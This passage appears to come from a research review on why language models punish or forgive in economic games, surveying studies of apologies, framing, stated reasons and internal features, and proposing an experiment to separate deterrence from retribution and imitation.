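An acknowledgment cue can contain several things that give a punisher different reasons to be lenient.

| Kind | Example | Pure deterrer | Retributive player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | "I took your points on purpose." | Punishes less only if people who admit an offence are easier to keep from repeating it | May punish less for honesty, or more because the guilt is now certain |
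| Remorse | "I am sorry." | Punishes less only if it leaves less reoffending to prevent | Punishes less if the offender seems to deserve less |
| Compensation | The offender returns some points | Punishes less if paying shows that he will behave better | Punishes less because the harm is smaller |
| Credible change of conduct | The offender can no longer take points | Has no reason to punish him | Can have as much reason to punish as before |

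Compensation also narrows the gap between the players, so someone who only dislikes being behind should respond to it and ignore the other three.

Real apologies usually combine several elements, such as accepting blame, expressing regret and promising not to repeat the wrong. Fischbacher and Utikal counted a message as an apology if it both accepted blame and expressed regret. Messages that did only one did not significantly reduce punishment, but there were too few of them to rule out a smaller effect. Fischer, Twardawski and colleagues found that victims were more willing to reconcile when the offender admitted the wrong and said that he would not do it again. Either the admission or the promise could have made the difference.

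Separating admission from remorse matters for language models, because the two may have opposite effects. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had language models act as jurors and rate how severely to treat a defendant. Remorse made a sizeable minority of the models more lenient and had no clear effect on half of them. It made Grok and a few GPT models harsher, and their explanations often treated the defendant's regret as an admission of guilt. Jurors give up nothing to punish, so this was not costly punishment either. A model that reacts in both ways could appear to ignore apologies because the two effects cancel out.

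### Apologies between language models

The most relevant study of language models in a game is *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 in a prisoner's dilemma. Each model played only against another copy of itself. The payoffs were penalties, so lower numbers are better.

| Outcome | Conventional | Mild | Harsh |
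|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 each | 2 each | 5 each |
| One defects | 0 for the defector, 10 for the other | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 |
| Both defect | 6 each | 8 each | 8 each |

Ufeoshi and colleagues chose one of the four possible outcomes of a round and told both agents it had ended that way, without having them play it. Each agent then decided whether to apologise and could write a message of up to 30 words. After seeing each other's decisions and messages, both agents chose whether to cooperate in the next round, and the trial ended.

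In 480 of these 8,640 two-agent trials, the agents knew only how the current round had ended. In another 7,680, they also read how the previous round had ended and who had apologised after it. In the remaining 480, they could offer compensation with an apology.

The best available measure of how a victim responds to an apology is their next move after a one-sided defection. The table gives the results for apologies without compensation.

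| Model | Offender cooperated after apologising (%) | Wronged player cooperated after the apology (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | 76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 46 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48 | 21 |

When a Claude offender did not apologise, the wronged player cooperated 46 per cent of the time, 30 percentage points less than after an apology. GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised after defecting, so there are too few cases without an apology to estimate its effect on their victims' cooperation.

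More than half of Gemini's wronged players defected on offenders who had apologised, although those offenders hardly ever defected again. This was more retaliation than was needed to prevent another offence. However, the wronged players had to choose before seeing the offender's next move, and they may not have treated the apology as credible. They may also have been following a strategy of defecting once and then returning to cooperation, but the trial can't show this because it had only one further move.

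Mistral's behaviour depended heavily on the players' history. It always apologised after being exploited, although it had done nothing wrong. When the agents knew only about the current round, all 30 of these trials ended in mutual defection, even though both players had apologised. When they also knew about the previous round, 103 of 480 trials ended in mutual cooperation, and almost all of these followed a round in which both had cooperated. Mistral therefore seems to have given more weight to how the players had behaved than to what they said, which is reasonable for a player who wants to predict reoffending.

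### What compensation added

In the compensation trials, an agent that apologised could take over some of the other player's penalty points. The next table covers the 30 trials per model in which only the apologiser had defected.

| Model | Offenders who paid | Average payment (points) | Wronged player cooperated after payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 6 of 14 |
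| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 |

Gemini shows the clearest difference. All eight wronged players cooperated after receiving compensation, compared with four of the 22 who received an apology without it. A difference this large is very unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.0001). Gemini's offenders paid 5 points on average, which would turn the original penalties of 0 and 10 into 5 each, so the victims may have been responding to the smaller gap between the players rather than to the offender's sincerity.

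Gemini's victims may also have treated an apology without payment as an insult when payment was possible. Only 18 per cent cooperated after such an apology, compared with 46 per cent in the trials where nobody could pay. This would resemble how Fischbacher and Utikal's participants punished silence when an apology was possible. But the two figures are not strictly comparable, because most of the trials behind the 46 per cent included a previous round and the compensation trials did not.

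Claude was not more lenient when an apology came with compensation. Both players cooperated in nine of the 16 trials with an apology alone, but in only three of the 14 with an apology and compensation.

Some of the defections after a payment may not have been retaliation. In one trial, a Claude offender apologised, took over 2 penalty points from the wronged player and suggested that both players choose Option A, which meant defecting, from then on. Both did, so the wronged player may have been accepting the offer.

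The same confusion may explain Mistral's low figure. When a Mistral agent had been exploited, its compensation message always encouraged both players to choose Option A, while its apology mentioned rebuilding trust. If the model treated Option A as cooperation, its defections are not evidence of an unforgiving attitude. Researchers should check that a model can identify which option harms the other player before they count its choice as retaliation.

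### Why the apology may not be the cause

The agents decided for themselves whether to apologise and whether to pay, so Ufeoshi and colleagues describe their results as associations and do not claim that an apology caused the other player to cooperate.

In trials with a previous round, a Claude offender apologised about 70 per cent of the time if both players had apologised after that round, but 23 per cent if only the offender had. The wronged player read the same history, so it might have cooperated more in the first case because of the earlier apologies, whether or not the offender apologised again. Claude's victims also cooperated more after an apology in trials without a previous round, but only 30 of those trials had a one-sided defection, and the penalties differed between them.

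Using the same model for both players makes the problem worse. Anything in the prompt that inclines Claude to make peace can lead the offender to apologise and the victim to cooperate, even if the victim ignores the apology. The offender's cooperation rose from 41 to 73 per cent when it apologised, about as much as the victim's. One would expect this if a shared cause affected both players, but also if the victim correctly took the apology as a sign of better behaviour.

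Besides expressing regret, many of the apologies proposed cooperating in the next round, and some promised to. A wronged player might cooperate because of the proposal, and would perhaps have done so if the proposal had come without an apology.

Defecting saves the wronged player between 2 and 5 points in all three versions, so it is not costly punishment and need not be revenge. Assigning apologies at random would not have changed this. Cooperating gives up those points, so Claude's higher rate of cooperation may reflect more trust in the offender rather than less desire to punish him.

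### What each explanation predicts

A player who punishes only to deter has reason to be lenient after an apology only if he expects more rounds and the apology means the offender is less likely to reoffend. A player who punishes for retribution can be lenient after an apology even towards someone he will never meet again, as Fischbacher and Utikal's participants were, and so can a model that imitates human forgiveness.

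Ufeoshi and colleagues told the agents that the game was repeated, but not how likely another round was. Deterrence, desert and imitation could therefore each lead a wronged player to cooperate after an apology, so the prompts do not separate their predictions.

Testing apologies for clearly deliberate offences may help to show whether a model is judging what the offender deserves or imitating human writing. If an apology matters because it suggests an accident, it should lose its effect when the victim knows that the offender acted on purpose. A model that responds only to the words "I am sorry" should be equally lenient whether or not the offence was clearly deliberate. This comparison is not conclusive by itself, because human writing also contains many apologies that nobody believes, and a model could learn to discount apologies by imitating it.

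Searches found no study that randomly varied whether an offender apologised and then let a language model pay to punish the offender. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) includes apologies and paid punishment, but in separate games. In one, the model decides how much money to entrust to a partner who previously returned nothing and either did or did not apologise. In the other, the model and another player were each meant to take $25 from a shared pool, but the other player took an extra $15, and the model can pay to punish him. The game descriptions don't include a version of the punishment game in which the other player apologises.

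## Deterrence reasoning, learned habit or imitation of text

At least four explanations would fit a language model's adjusting its punishment to observers, future rounds and apologies, and not all of them involve trying to deter anyone. They are hard to tell apart in ordinary situations, where words such as "watched" and "sorry" usually come with real changes in what punishment can achieve. Their predictions differ when a researcher changes only the wording or only the incentives.

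### Four explanations

A model that reasons about deterrence estimates what a punishment will achieve and compares this with what it would give up by punishing. It doesn't have to write down the earlier formula for deterrent value, but its choice has to depend on the same quantities.

A model with a learned habit punishes in situations where punishment usually deters, without working out whether it will deter this time. Similarly, a shopkeeper who calls the police on every shoplifter may prevent a good deal of theft without estimating how much.

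In category retrieval, the model recognises a type of game and gives the response associated with it. Teo thinks the Qwen 2.5 models did this when they contributed more in open-ended games but ignored the announcement of a last round. In surface imitation, the model reacts to a word such as "watched" or "sorry" the way people in written text do, whether or not the word changes what punishment would achieve.

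Testing these explanations requires a precise idea of what it means to change only the wording. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) provides one for games in which two players each choose once. A new description of a game is payoff-equivalent if it offers the same actions, possibly under new names, and every combination of actions gives each player the same payoff as before:

u′(ℓ₁(a₁), ℓ₂(a₂)) = u(a₁, a₂)

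Here a₁ and a₂ are the two players' actions, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ map those actions to their new names, and u and u′ are a player's payoffs under the old and new descriptions. Calling punishment a "deduction" instead of a "fee" satisfies this condition if the numbers stay the same. In a test of deterrence, the two descriptions must also match in the continuation probability and in what observers will learn and be able to do.

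| Change to the prompt | Calculation | Learned habit | Category retrieval | Surface imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording, same incentives | No change | No change if the situation is still recognisable | Change only if it looks like a different type of game | Change if a familiar cue word appears or disappears |
| Lower continuation probability, same wording | Less punishment | Slightly less punishment, or no change | No change | No change |
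| Observers who can never affect the punisher | No change | More punishment | No change | More punishment |
| Observers who may later offend, described in unfamiliar words | More punishment | More punishment if the model recognises that others will find out | No change | No change |

Habit and imitation both predict more punishment in front of observers who can never affect the punisher, so this result alone would not separate them. Their predictions differ when the prompt conveys, without any of the usual words, that others will find out. Only a habit would then increase punishment, because imitation responds to the words and not to the situation. A habit can also be learned from text, if human writing taught the model to punish more whenever others will find out, however the prompt conveys this.

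A model that calculates the effects of punishment can still respond to wording, because wording affects how it predicts other players will act. For example, a prompt that calls the offender a "friend" may change how much the model predicts punishment will influence him, even if the payoffs stay the same.

### People who deter without calculating

People often punish in ways that deter, although deterrence does not guide them. In *Why Do We Punish?*, Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002) had people sentence offenders in written cases. Some details, such as the seriousness of the offence, affected how much punishment the offender deserved. Others, such as how likely the authorities were to detect that kind of offence, mattered only for deterrence.

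Someone who sets penalties to deter should choose harsher ones when detection is less likely. If an offence earns the offender $100 and the authorities catch half of all offenders, the penalty has to exceed $200 to make the offence unprofitable on average. If they catch only one in ten, it has to exceed $1,000. The participants' sentences closely followed the seriousness of the offence but not the likelihood of detection. In another study, participants said they favoured deterrence, but their sentences still followed what the offender deserved.

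Recommending a sentence costs nothing, but the men in Crockett and colleagues' experiment paid to punish, even when the offender would never find out. Outside the laboratory, offenders usually notice when somebody punishes them, so a person with the same desire for retribution will deter some of them without intending to.

A person who always punishes may even deter more offenders than one who calculates whether punishing is worthwhile. In the earlier example, it is not worthwhile when the continuation probability is 0.2 and there are no observers. A victim who calculates will therefore let the offence pass, and an offender who knows this can safely exploit him. The offender has a reason to leave the victim alone if he knows that the victim will punish even when it isn't worthwhile.

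*Signaling When No One Is Watching* (Jordan and Rand, 2020) provides evidence of such a habit. In its anonymous, one-shot experiments, punishing a selfish person could not improve anyone's reputation. Some participants could also share money with a third person. Sharing shows trustworthiness more directly than punishing does, so if others had been watching, participants who could not share would have had more reason to signal it by punishing. Those participants reported more outrage and punished more, even though nobody would know.

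Jordan and Rand conclude that people rely on a rule of thumb that their reputation is usually at stake. Their evidence is that the chance to share had a larger effect on people who tend to deliberate less. The habit they describe is suited to looking trustworthy rather than deterring offenders, but a habit suited to deterrence could work the same way.

These results don't suggest that people punish by copying what they have read, so a language model that ignores the details of deterrent value isn't necessarily imitating text either. It could have learned a habit if its developers rewarded it during training for doing well in repeated interactions, or picked one up from the writing of people who have it. Existing studies of punishment do not trace a model's behaviour to either source.

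### Published experiments in the training data

Imitation is nonetheless a more serious possibility for language models than for people, because models learn from so much text and many of the games in these studies are famous. A model may have been trained on both reports of how people play the ultimatum game and textbook explanations of how a selfish player should play it. Cross and colleagues based their test of public and private punishment on an experiment published in 2016, years before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so the model may have learned from descriptions of the experiment that people trust punishers. But if it did, that was not enough to reproduce the result without personas and a question about the other player.

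Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, raise the same possibility about the ultimatum game. They offered models every unfair whole-dollar split of sums from $5 to $15 and measured how often the models rejected them. They then induced sadness or disgust, either by describing the emotion in the prompt or by adding a pattern associated with it to the model's internal activity. Both emotions make people reject more unfair offers, and most of the models also rejected more. Tak and colleagues suggest this may be because the game is so widely studied that training data contain good descriptions of how emotions affect it.

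Tak and colleagues did not test their suggestion, which concerns the effect of emotions, not how often models reject unfair offers without them. Other results in their study show that documentation cannot be the whole explanation. The endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more money for an object they own than they would pay to buy it, is one of the best-known findings in behavioural economics, but all the models they tested for it showed the opposite. Qwen3-4B, for example, asked for $5.17 on average when selling and offered $7.89 when buying.

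Anger also made many of the models recommend more help for people in financial difficulty, whereas it makes people recommend less. If models simply reproduced well-documented findings, their results should have been closer to those of people. Tak and colleagues think the low selling prices may come from training models to be helpful, which could lead them to favour fair prices over profitable ones. A model's readiness to punish may likewise depend partly on how its developers trained it after it had learned from text.

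### Framing against payoffs

If models respond more to the story around a game than to its payoffs, they are unlikely to be calculating deterrent value. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) compared the effects of story and payoffs in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, which newer models have since replaced. The study used four games in which two players each decide whether to cooperate: the prisoner's dilemma, Prisoner's Delight, Stag Hunt and Snowdrift. In Prisoner's Delight, cooperating always gives a player the higher payoff. In Stag Hunt and Snowdrift, the better choice depends on what the other player does.

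Lorè and Heydari set each game in five contexts: a summit between heads of state, a meeting of two chief executives, a joint environmental commitment, a conversation between colleagues competing for promotion, and one between friends seeking a compromise. They ran each of the 20 combinations of game and context 300 times per model and scored how much each game and context helped predict the model's choices. The table gives the average scores.

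| Model | Average importance of the game | Average importance of the context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| GPT-4 | 0.158 | 0.049 |
| LLaMa-2 | 0.056 | 0.046 |

GPT-3.5 usually defected, so neither context nor the game affected its choices much, though context mattered about three times as much as the game. For GPT-4, the game mattered more than context, and most of context's effect came from friendship. When the players were friends, GPT-4 cooperated in every game, including the prisoner's dilemma. Its explanations stressed the value of long-term relationships, even though this contradicted the description of the game.

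GPT-4 may have been imitating how friends behave in stories, or it may have inferred from the word "friends" that the players would meet again. Either way, that word affected its choices more than the stated incentives did. A model could likewise forgive an offender because the offender is described as a friend, and an experimenter might then mistake its leniency for a sensible response to the prospect of many future rounds.

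Even when GPT-4 responded to the payoffs, it did so crudely. Outside the friendship context, it generally cooperated in the two games where mutual cooperation gives a player the highest payoff, and defected in the two where defecting against a cooperator does. This rule works poorly in Snowdrift, one of the latter two, because a player who expects the other to defect earns more by cooperating. GPT-4 also tended to describe other games as versions of the prisoner's dilemma, which suggests that it was recalling a familiar type of game.

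*GT-HarmBench* (2026) also found that the presentation of a game affects how models play. It placed models in realistic scenarios with the structure of well-known games. Adding explicit numerical payoffs made the models play more selfishly. When they were given only the payoffs of 490 prisoner's dilemmas, without a story, the vast majority of the models defected, as game theory predicts for selfish players.

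The numbers may have led the models to recognise a textbook problem and give the textbook answer. But they also made the stakes clearer, and removing the story removed the people whom defecting would harm, so a model that weighed consequences could also have changed its choice. This complicates research on punishment, because a prompt that specifies payoffs and a continuation probability may itself encourage a model to act like a selfish player from game theory. The same model might seem to punish for deterrence in that format and for retribution in a story.

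*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested five models on one repeated game at ten payoff scales. Multiplying every payoff by the same factor doesn't change a player's incentives. For example, giving up 20 points to punish someone and prevent a loss of 60 is as worthwhile as giving up 2 to prevent a loss of 6. But the scale affected both how often the models cooperated and the sequences of moves they made.

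This counts against exact calculation in those models, although people may also take a game more seriously when the sums are larger. It is also weak evidence of imitation, because a habit could respond to large numbers too. Framing effects in general don't show that a model is imitating text, since people are susceptible to them as well. Lorè and Heydari cite research in which people made different choices when a game had a Wall Street theme than when it had a community theme. A framing effect is evidence of imitation only if it disappears when other words convey the same situation.

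### What stated reasons can show

Language models can explain why they punished, and some of their explanations sound like deterrence. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) published several explanations from a third-party punishment game in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*. In four of their examples, one player had kept $18 of $30 and given $12 to another. An onlooker with $10 could pay $5 to take away everything the first player had kept. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each played the onlooker twice, once as a caring and agreeable doctor and once as an anxious and disagreeable civil servant, and both models punished each time.

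As the doctor, GPT-4o wrote that holding the player accountable "encourages a more equitable distribution in future rounds". As the civil servant, it also mentioned improving future rounds. But under the rules, the onlooker would face two new players in every round, and the rules included nothing about later players hearing of earlier punishments. There was therefore no reason to expect punishment to improve the rounds GPT-4o still had to play.

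GPT-4o may have meant that the offender would treat other people better, although the rules don't specify whether he would play again. It may also have reacted to the phrase "multi-round game" at the start of the instructions. If so, it used the language of deterrence without checking whether deterrence was possible.

DeepSeek-V3 gave different reasons for the same choice to punish. As the doctor, it cited a strong altruistic tendency and concern for others. As the civil servant, it wrote that low agreeableness reduced its sympathy for the offender and that high neuroticism made it react more strongly to unfairness. The model could apparently use either personality to justify punishment. Its explanation as the doctor also commented on the emotion rating it had given after choosing, so it probably wrote that explanation after making the decision.

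In another pair of examples, GPT-3.5 judged a player who had kept $20 and given away $10. When punishing was free, it called the split self-serving and unjust, and punished the player. When punishing cost $2, it called the same split not entirely fair but not far off, and accepted it. Its description of the split changed with the cost of punishing, which looks more like justifying a choice than reasoning towards one.

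Zhou and colleagues selected these examples, so they don't show how common such explanations are. They also acknowledge that more research is needed to tell whether their agents reason about social situations or generalise superficially from training data.

Ufeoshi and colleagues provide many more trials in which to compare agents' reasons with their later behaviour. After deciding whether to apologise, each agent picked a reason from a fixed list and then chose its next move. The table covers trials in which exactly one player had defected in the previous round and that player gave "repair trust" as its reason.

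| Model | Both players cooperated next (%) | Both players defected next (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74 | 21 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 23 | 49 |

Mistral's offenders therefore defected again in at least 49 per cent of the trials where they claimed to be repairing trust. Claude's behaviour usually matched its stated reason better, but not always. In one trial, a Claude offender proposed that both players cooperate, then defected while its partner cooperated.

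The reason may still have been true despite the mismatch, because the agents were explaining their apologies, not their next moves. Mistral's compensation messages suggest that it may also have confused the two options. But the same reason preceded very different behaviour in different models, so a model whose stated reason for punishing is "to discourage future offences" may not punish less when there are no future rounds.

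Reasons that a model writes before deciding deserve more weight than reasons it writes afterwards, because they can influence the decision. Tak and colleagues offered models a choice between a certain sum and a gamble with known odds. When the models answered without written reasoning, many of their choices hardly depended on which option was worth more on average. When they reasoned in writing first, they switched sharply from the certain sum to the gamble once the gamble was worth more. Estimating deterrent value requires similar arithmetic, since a player has to multiply a harm by a probability and compare the result with the price of punishing. Reasoning models may therefore be capable of this arithmetic, but in a punishment game they would first have to estimate how much the punishment would change the offender's behaviour.

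A model can also use written reasoning to imitate people. When Tak and colleagues described an emotion in the prompt, the models reasoned calmly about how someone with that emotion would act and then chose accordingly. A model told that it has an audience could likewise reason that people punish more when others are watching, and then punish more itself. That reasoning might guide its choice, but it would not be about deterrence.

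### What a model's internal activity could add

Researchers can also look inside a model for the causes of its choices. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose internal activity anyone can study. They had it play the dictator game, in which it decides how much of a sum to give to an anonymous recipient.

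The model gave away 49.1 per cent of the money on average when the prompt called it a "generous" decision maker, and 22.1 per cent when that one word was changed to "selfish". With neither word, it gave 46.4 per cent.

Reading a prompt produces a large pattern of numbers at each of the model's 32 layers. Zhang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks such a pattern down into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. To find the features linked to giving, they calculated

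score = (h_generous − h_selfish) · d

where h_generous and h_selfish are the patterns that the two prompts produce and d is the direction of a feature. A large positive or negative score means that the feature accounts for much of the difference between the patterns. They kept only features that scored consistently in eight further pairs of prompts, which used other sums and wording, such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". From these they selected the 2,048 with the largest scores, or 0.024 per cent of all the features.

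To test whether features that are active when the model gives more money also cause the giving, Zhang and colleagues reran the "generous" prompt but replaced the activity of selected features with its values from the "selfish" prompt. They did this separately for 328 features that were relatively more active in tasks requiring several steps of reasoning and 327 that were relatively more active in quick judgements. Replacing the first group's activity lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the prompts. Doing the same for the second group lowered it by 1.0 point, and for a random set of other candidate features by 0.6.

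Zhang and colleagues then combined the differences in both groups of features into one pattern and added it to the model's activity under a neutral prompt. The pattern also changed the model's behaviour in games that they had not used to find the features. In a trust game, the model normally invested 16.4 per cent of its money. It invested 43.2 per cent when they added the pattern and 2.8 per cent when they subtracted it.

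The result closest to punishment comes from the ultimatum game, where adding the "generous" pattern raised the lowest offer the model would accept. A more generous responder should accept lower offers, so the pattern may have more to do with equal division than with generosity. A model that accepts only equal splits will give up money to reject unfair ones.

The pattern might also just push the model towards larger numbers, since giving more, investing more and demanding more all mean naming a higher number. To check this, Zhang and colleagues applied the pattern to three numerical puzzles and found almost no change in the answers. But each puzzle has a single correct answer, which may be harder to shift than a preference.

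The transfer between games counts against the idea that the model retrieves a separate response for each game. It doesn't rule out imitation, because Zhang and colleagues found the features using words such as "generous". If the model has learned how generous people behave in text, the features could represent that knowledge and influence its choices in any game. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their labels for the features are only descriptive and that they don't fully know how the features interact.

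To find features linked to deterrence, a researcher should compare prompts that differ in incentives rather than in persona. Two prompts could be identical except that one gives the chance of another round as 0.8 and the other as 0.2. If copying the activity of certain features from the first prompt into the second increased punishment, and copying random features did not, those features would help cause the model's response to future rounds.

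This would still not be enough, because a feature that represents the chance of another round would also matter for cooperation. Evidence of deterrence would require features that combine everything that affects deterrent value. These features should be more active when observers may later offend and less active after a credible apology, but not respond to observers who can never affect the punisher.

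The features' effect should also depend on how many points the model must give up to punish. In the earlier example, raising the continuation probability from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the value of punishment from 0.375 to 6 points. Copying the features should therefore make the model punish when it must give up 2 points but not when it must give up 8. If copying them made the model punish however many points it had to give up, the features would be more likely to represent anger or a general willingness to punish.

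The other explanations would involve different features. If a model is imitating text, it should have features that respond to words like "watched" or "sorry" and affect punishment even when the prompt makes clear that the observers or the apology change nothing. If it has learned a habit, it might have a feature for being found out that is active however the prompt conveys this. If it is retrieving a category, the important features should identify the type of game and stay the same when the continuation probability changes.

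Tak et al. and Zhang et al. both changed how models respond to unfair offers by altering the models' internal activity, but neither study varied what rejecting an offer could achieve later. Such research requires access to a model's internal activity, which the developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini do not generally give to outsiders. A small open model such as Llama-3.1-8B may be unable to calculate deterrent value, so not finding these features in it would be weak evidence about larger models.

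## An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers can also test these explanations from the outside, with prompts in which the wording suggests one response and the incentives favour another. Nobody has run the experiment proposed below. Its payoffs and predictions are invented, but much of its method follows published guidance on testing language models as experimental subjects.

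### The game

The model and another player, the divider, start with 20 points each. The divider then splits another 30 points, either equally or by keeping 20 and giving the model 10. The model can respond by spending 0 to 10 of its own points, each of which removes 3 from the divider. The unfair split earns the divider 5 more points than the equal one, so the model needs to spend only 2 to make it unprofitable.

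In a second version, the model sees the divider treat somebody else unfairly. It starts with 30 points, as many as a victim has when deciding, and receives the divider's splits itself in any later rounds. A player who punishes only to protect itself should spend the same amount on punishment in both versions. Li and Shirado's games did not allow this comparison, because their victims and onlookers responded to different offences.

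The researcher assigns three features of the game at random.

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Observers who learn what the model spent | 0, 1 or 10 |
| Chance after each round of another with the same divider | 0, 0.2 or 0.8 |
| Acknowledgment by the divider | None, an apology in words, or the same words and a payment of 6 points |

These values give 27 combinations, or 54 with both versions of the game. Random assignment matters most for the apology, because the agents in the study by Ufeoshi and colleagues chose whether to apologise.

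In every combination, ten other players will each divide 30 points with the model once. The experiment varies only how many of them learn what the model spent on punishment, because adding observers would otherwise also add future encounters. The observers cannot punish anyone. The model can again spend up to 10 points on punishment after each later split, so future dividers have a reason to fear it. After the first split, nobody plays with anyone except the model, so it cannot be punishing to protect other people. The analysis uses only the model's first decision, because later ones would depend on how each game had gone.

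### What a pure deterrer would spend

A player can calculate deterrent value only if it knows how dividers respond to losing points. The prompt should therefore include this information, which could come from a pilot study with real dividers. Suppose the pilot found these rates, with the rate for each odd number of points halfway between the rates for the even numbers on either side.

| Points spent on punishment | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
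|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later splits that were unfair (%) | 60 | 40 | 25 | 18 | 14 | 12 |

Suppose also that seeing a punishment affects observers half as much as receiving one affects the offender. A pure deterrer then chooses the amount x that maximises

(5N + 2.5m) × (0.60 − r(x)) − x

where N is the expected number of further rounds with the offender, m is the number of observers and r(x) is the rate of unfair splits after a punishment of x points. This is the earlier formula for deterrent value, except that the effect of punishment now depends on its size. It ignores anything the model might spend in later rounds.

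With a 0.8 chance of another round and no observers, N is 4. Spending 4 points prevents an expected loss of 20 × 0.35 = 7 points, for a net gain of 3. The net gain is 2 from spending 2 points and 2.4 from spending 6, so spending 4 is best.

The experiment also has to set how often dividers are unfair after each kind of acknowledgment. Those who only apologised in words could be unfair as often as those who stayed silent. Those who also paid 6 points, more than they had gained, could be unfair in 15 per cent of later splits if the victim let them off and 12 per cent if the victim punished them. The table gives the best amount to spend in each of the 27 combinations.

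| Chance of another round | Observers | Silence or words alone | Words and payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.2 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 0.2 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0 or 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

A single observer never changes the best amount to spend on punishment, because deterring one person from one offence is worth too little. A model that spends more as soon as anyone is watching is not calculating deterrent value correctly. Raising the chance of another round from 0 to 0.2 should not change the amount either, and if it does, the model is probably responding to the mention of further rounds. A divider who has apologised and paid should still lose points in front of ten observers, because letting him off would do nothing to discourage them.

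These exact figures could make models play more selfishly, as explicit payoffs did in *GT-HarmBench*. Half of the runs should therefore describe the rates in words, such as "most dividers who lost points were fairer afterwards". That is enough to infer the direction of each change, though not the exact amounts.

### Conditions in which wording and incentives disagree

Seven further conditions either change what punishment can achieve without using the usual cue words, or use those words without changing what it can achieve. They follow the main comparisons in the next table. Desert is the retributive motive, and reputation-seeking here means only wanting to look trustworthy to people who can reward the model later. Each entry shows how a player with only that motive would change its spending. Unless otherwise noted, there are no observers and the chance of another round is 0.8.

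| Condition | Compared with | Deterrence | Desert | Reputation-seeking | Surface imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten observers who will later divide points with the model | No observers | More | No change | More | More |
| 0.8 chance of another round | 0.2 chance | More | No change | No change | No change |
| Apology in words | Silence | No change | Less | No change | Less |
| Apology and payment | Apology in words | Less | Less | No change | Less |
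| Ten observers who will never meet the model | No observers | No change | No change | No change | More |
| Ten observers who can later give the model points but whom it cannot punish | No observers | No change | No change | More | More |
| Many rounds, each with a new divider who knows nothing of earlier ones | One round | No change | No change | No change | More |
| Apology from a program that always makes the same split | Same program, no apology | No change | No change | No change | Less |
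| Binding commitment to equal splits, without an apology | No commitment | Less | No change | No change | No change |
| Divider who is less fair after punishment | Divider who is fairer after it | Less | No change | No change | No change |
| Divider who never learns of the punishment | Divider who learns of it | Less | No change | No change | No change |

Deterrence and reputation-seeking both predict that the model will spend more on punishment in front of observers who will later divide points with it. Reputation-seeking also predicts more spending in front of observers who can only give the model points and have no reason to fear it, but deterrence does not.

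The desert and imitation explanations both predict that the model will punish less after a spoken apology. Their predictions differ when the apology comes from a program that always makes the same split. Such a program cannot be sorry, so only imitation predicts that its apology will reduce punishment. This comparison works only if the model spends something on punishing the program when it doesn't apologize, because otherwise an apology cannot lower the amount.

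A model that seeks a reputation should spend more on punishment in front of observers who can reward it, but not in front of observers who will never meet it. Imitation predicts more spending in front of both, and so does a desire for approval for its own sake. To distinguish these last two, half of the prompts should convey the audience without words such as "watched" or "observer", for instance by saying that ten players will receive a list of what everyone spent. Extra spending that comes from a desire for approval or a learned habit should persist after this change, but extra spending that comes from imitation of the familiar words should not.

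The last three conditions separate deterrence from the other explanations, although each has a weakness. A voluntary commitment to equal splits may look like remorse, which would give a retributive player a reason to be lenient, so a lottery should impose equal splits in some runs. Hiding the punishment may not satisfy a retributive player who, like the participants in Gollwitzer and colleagues' experiments, wants the offender to understand why he lost points. The condition in which the divider reacts badly avoids this problem because he knows that he was punished and why, and only the effect of the punishment changes.

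### How many trials the experiment needs

The best available guide to the size of an audience effect is the one that Cross and colleagues found, with 64.8 per cent of agents punishing in public and 48.9 per cent in private. The number of independent trials needed in each condition to detect a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

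The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 from an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With these rates, n is about 150.

Many of the predictions concern interactions, such as whether payment lowers punishment more when the chance of another round is 0.8 than when it is 0.2. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its estimate includes random variation from four groups instead of two. Detecting an interaction of 16 percentage points takes about 300 trials in each of the four groups. Detecting one half as large takes four times as many, or about 1,200 in each group.

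Those figures are for a yes-or-no choice, but the proposed experiment also records how much the model spends. If the amounts have a standard deviation of 3 points, detecting an average difference of 1 point takes about 140 trials in each condition, and detecting an interaction of 1 point takes about 280 in each group.

Many entries in the table of predictions are "no change", and failing to find a significant difference does not confirm them. The researcher has to decide beforehand what size of difference would matter, and then show that any real difference is smaller. With 300 independent trials in each condition and the same standard deviation, the margin of error is about half a point, which is small enough to rule out a difference of 1 point if the observed difference is close to zero.

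### Why repeated answers are not separate subjects

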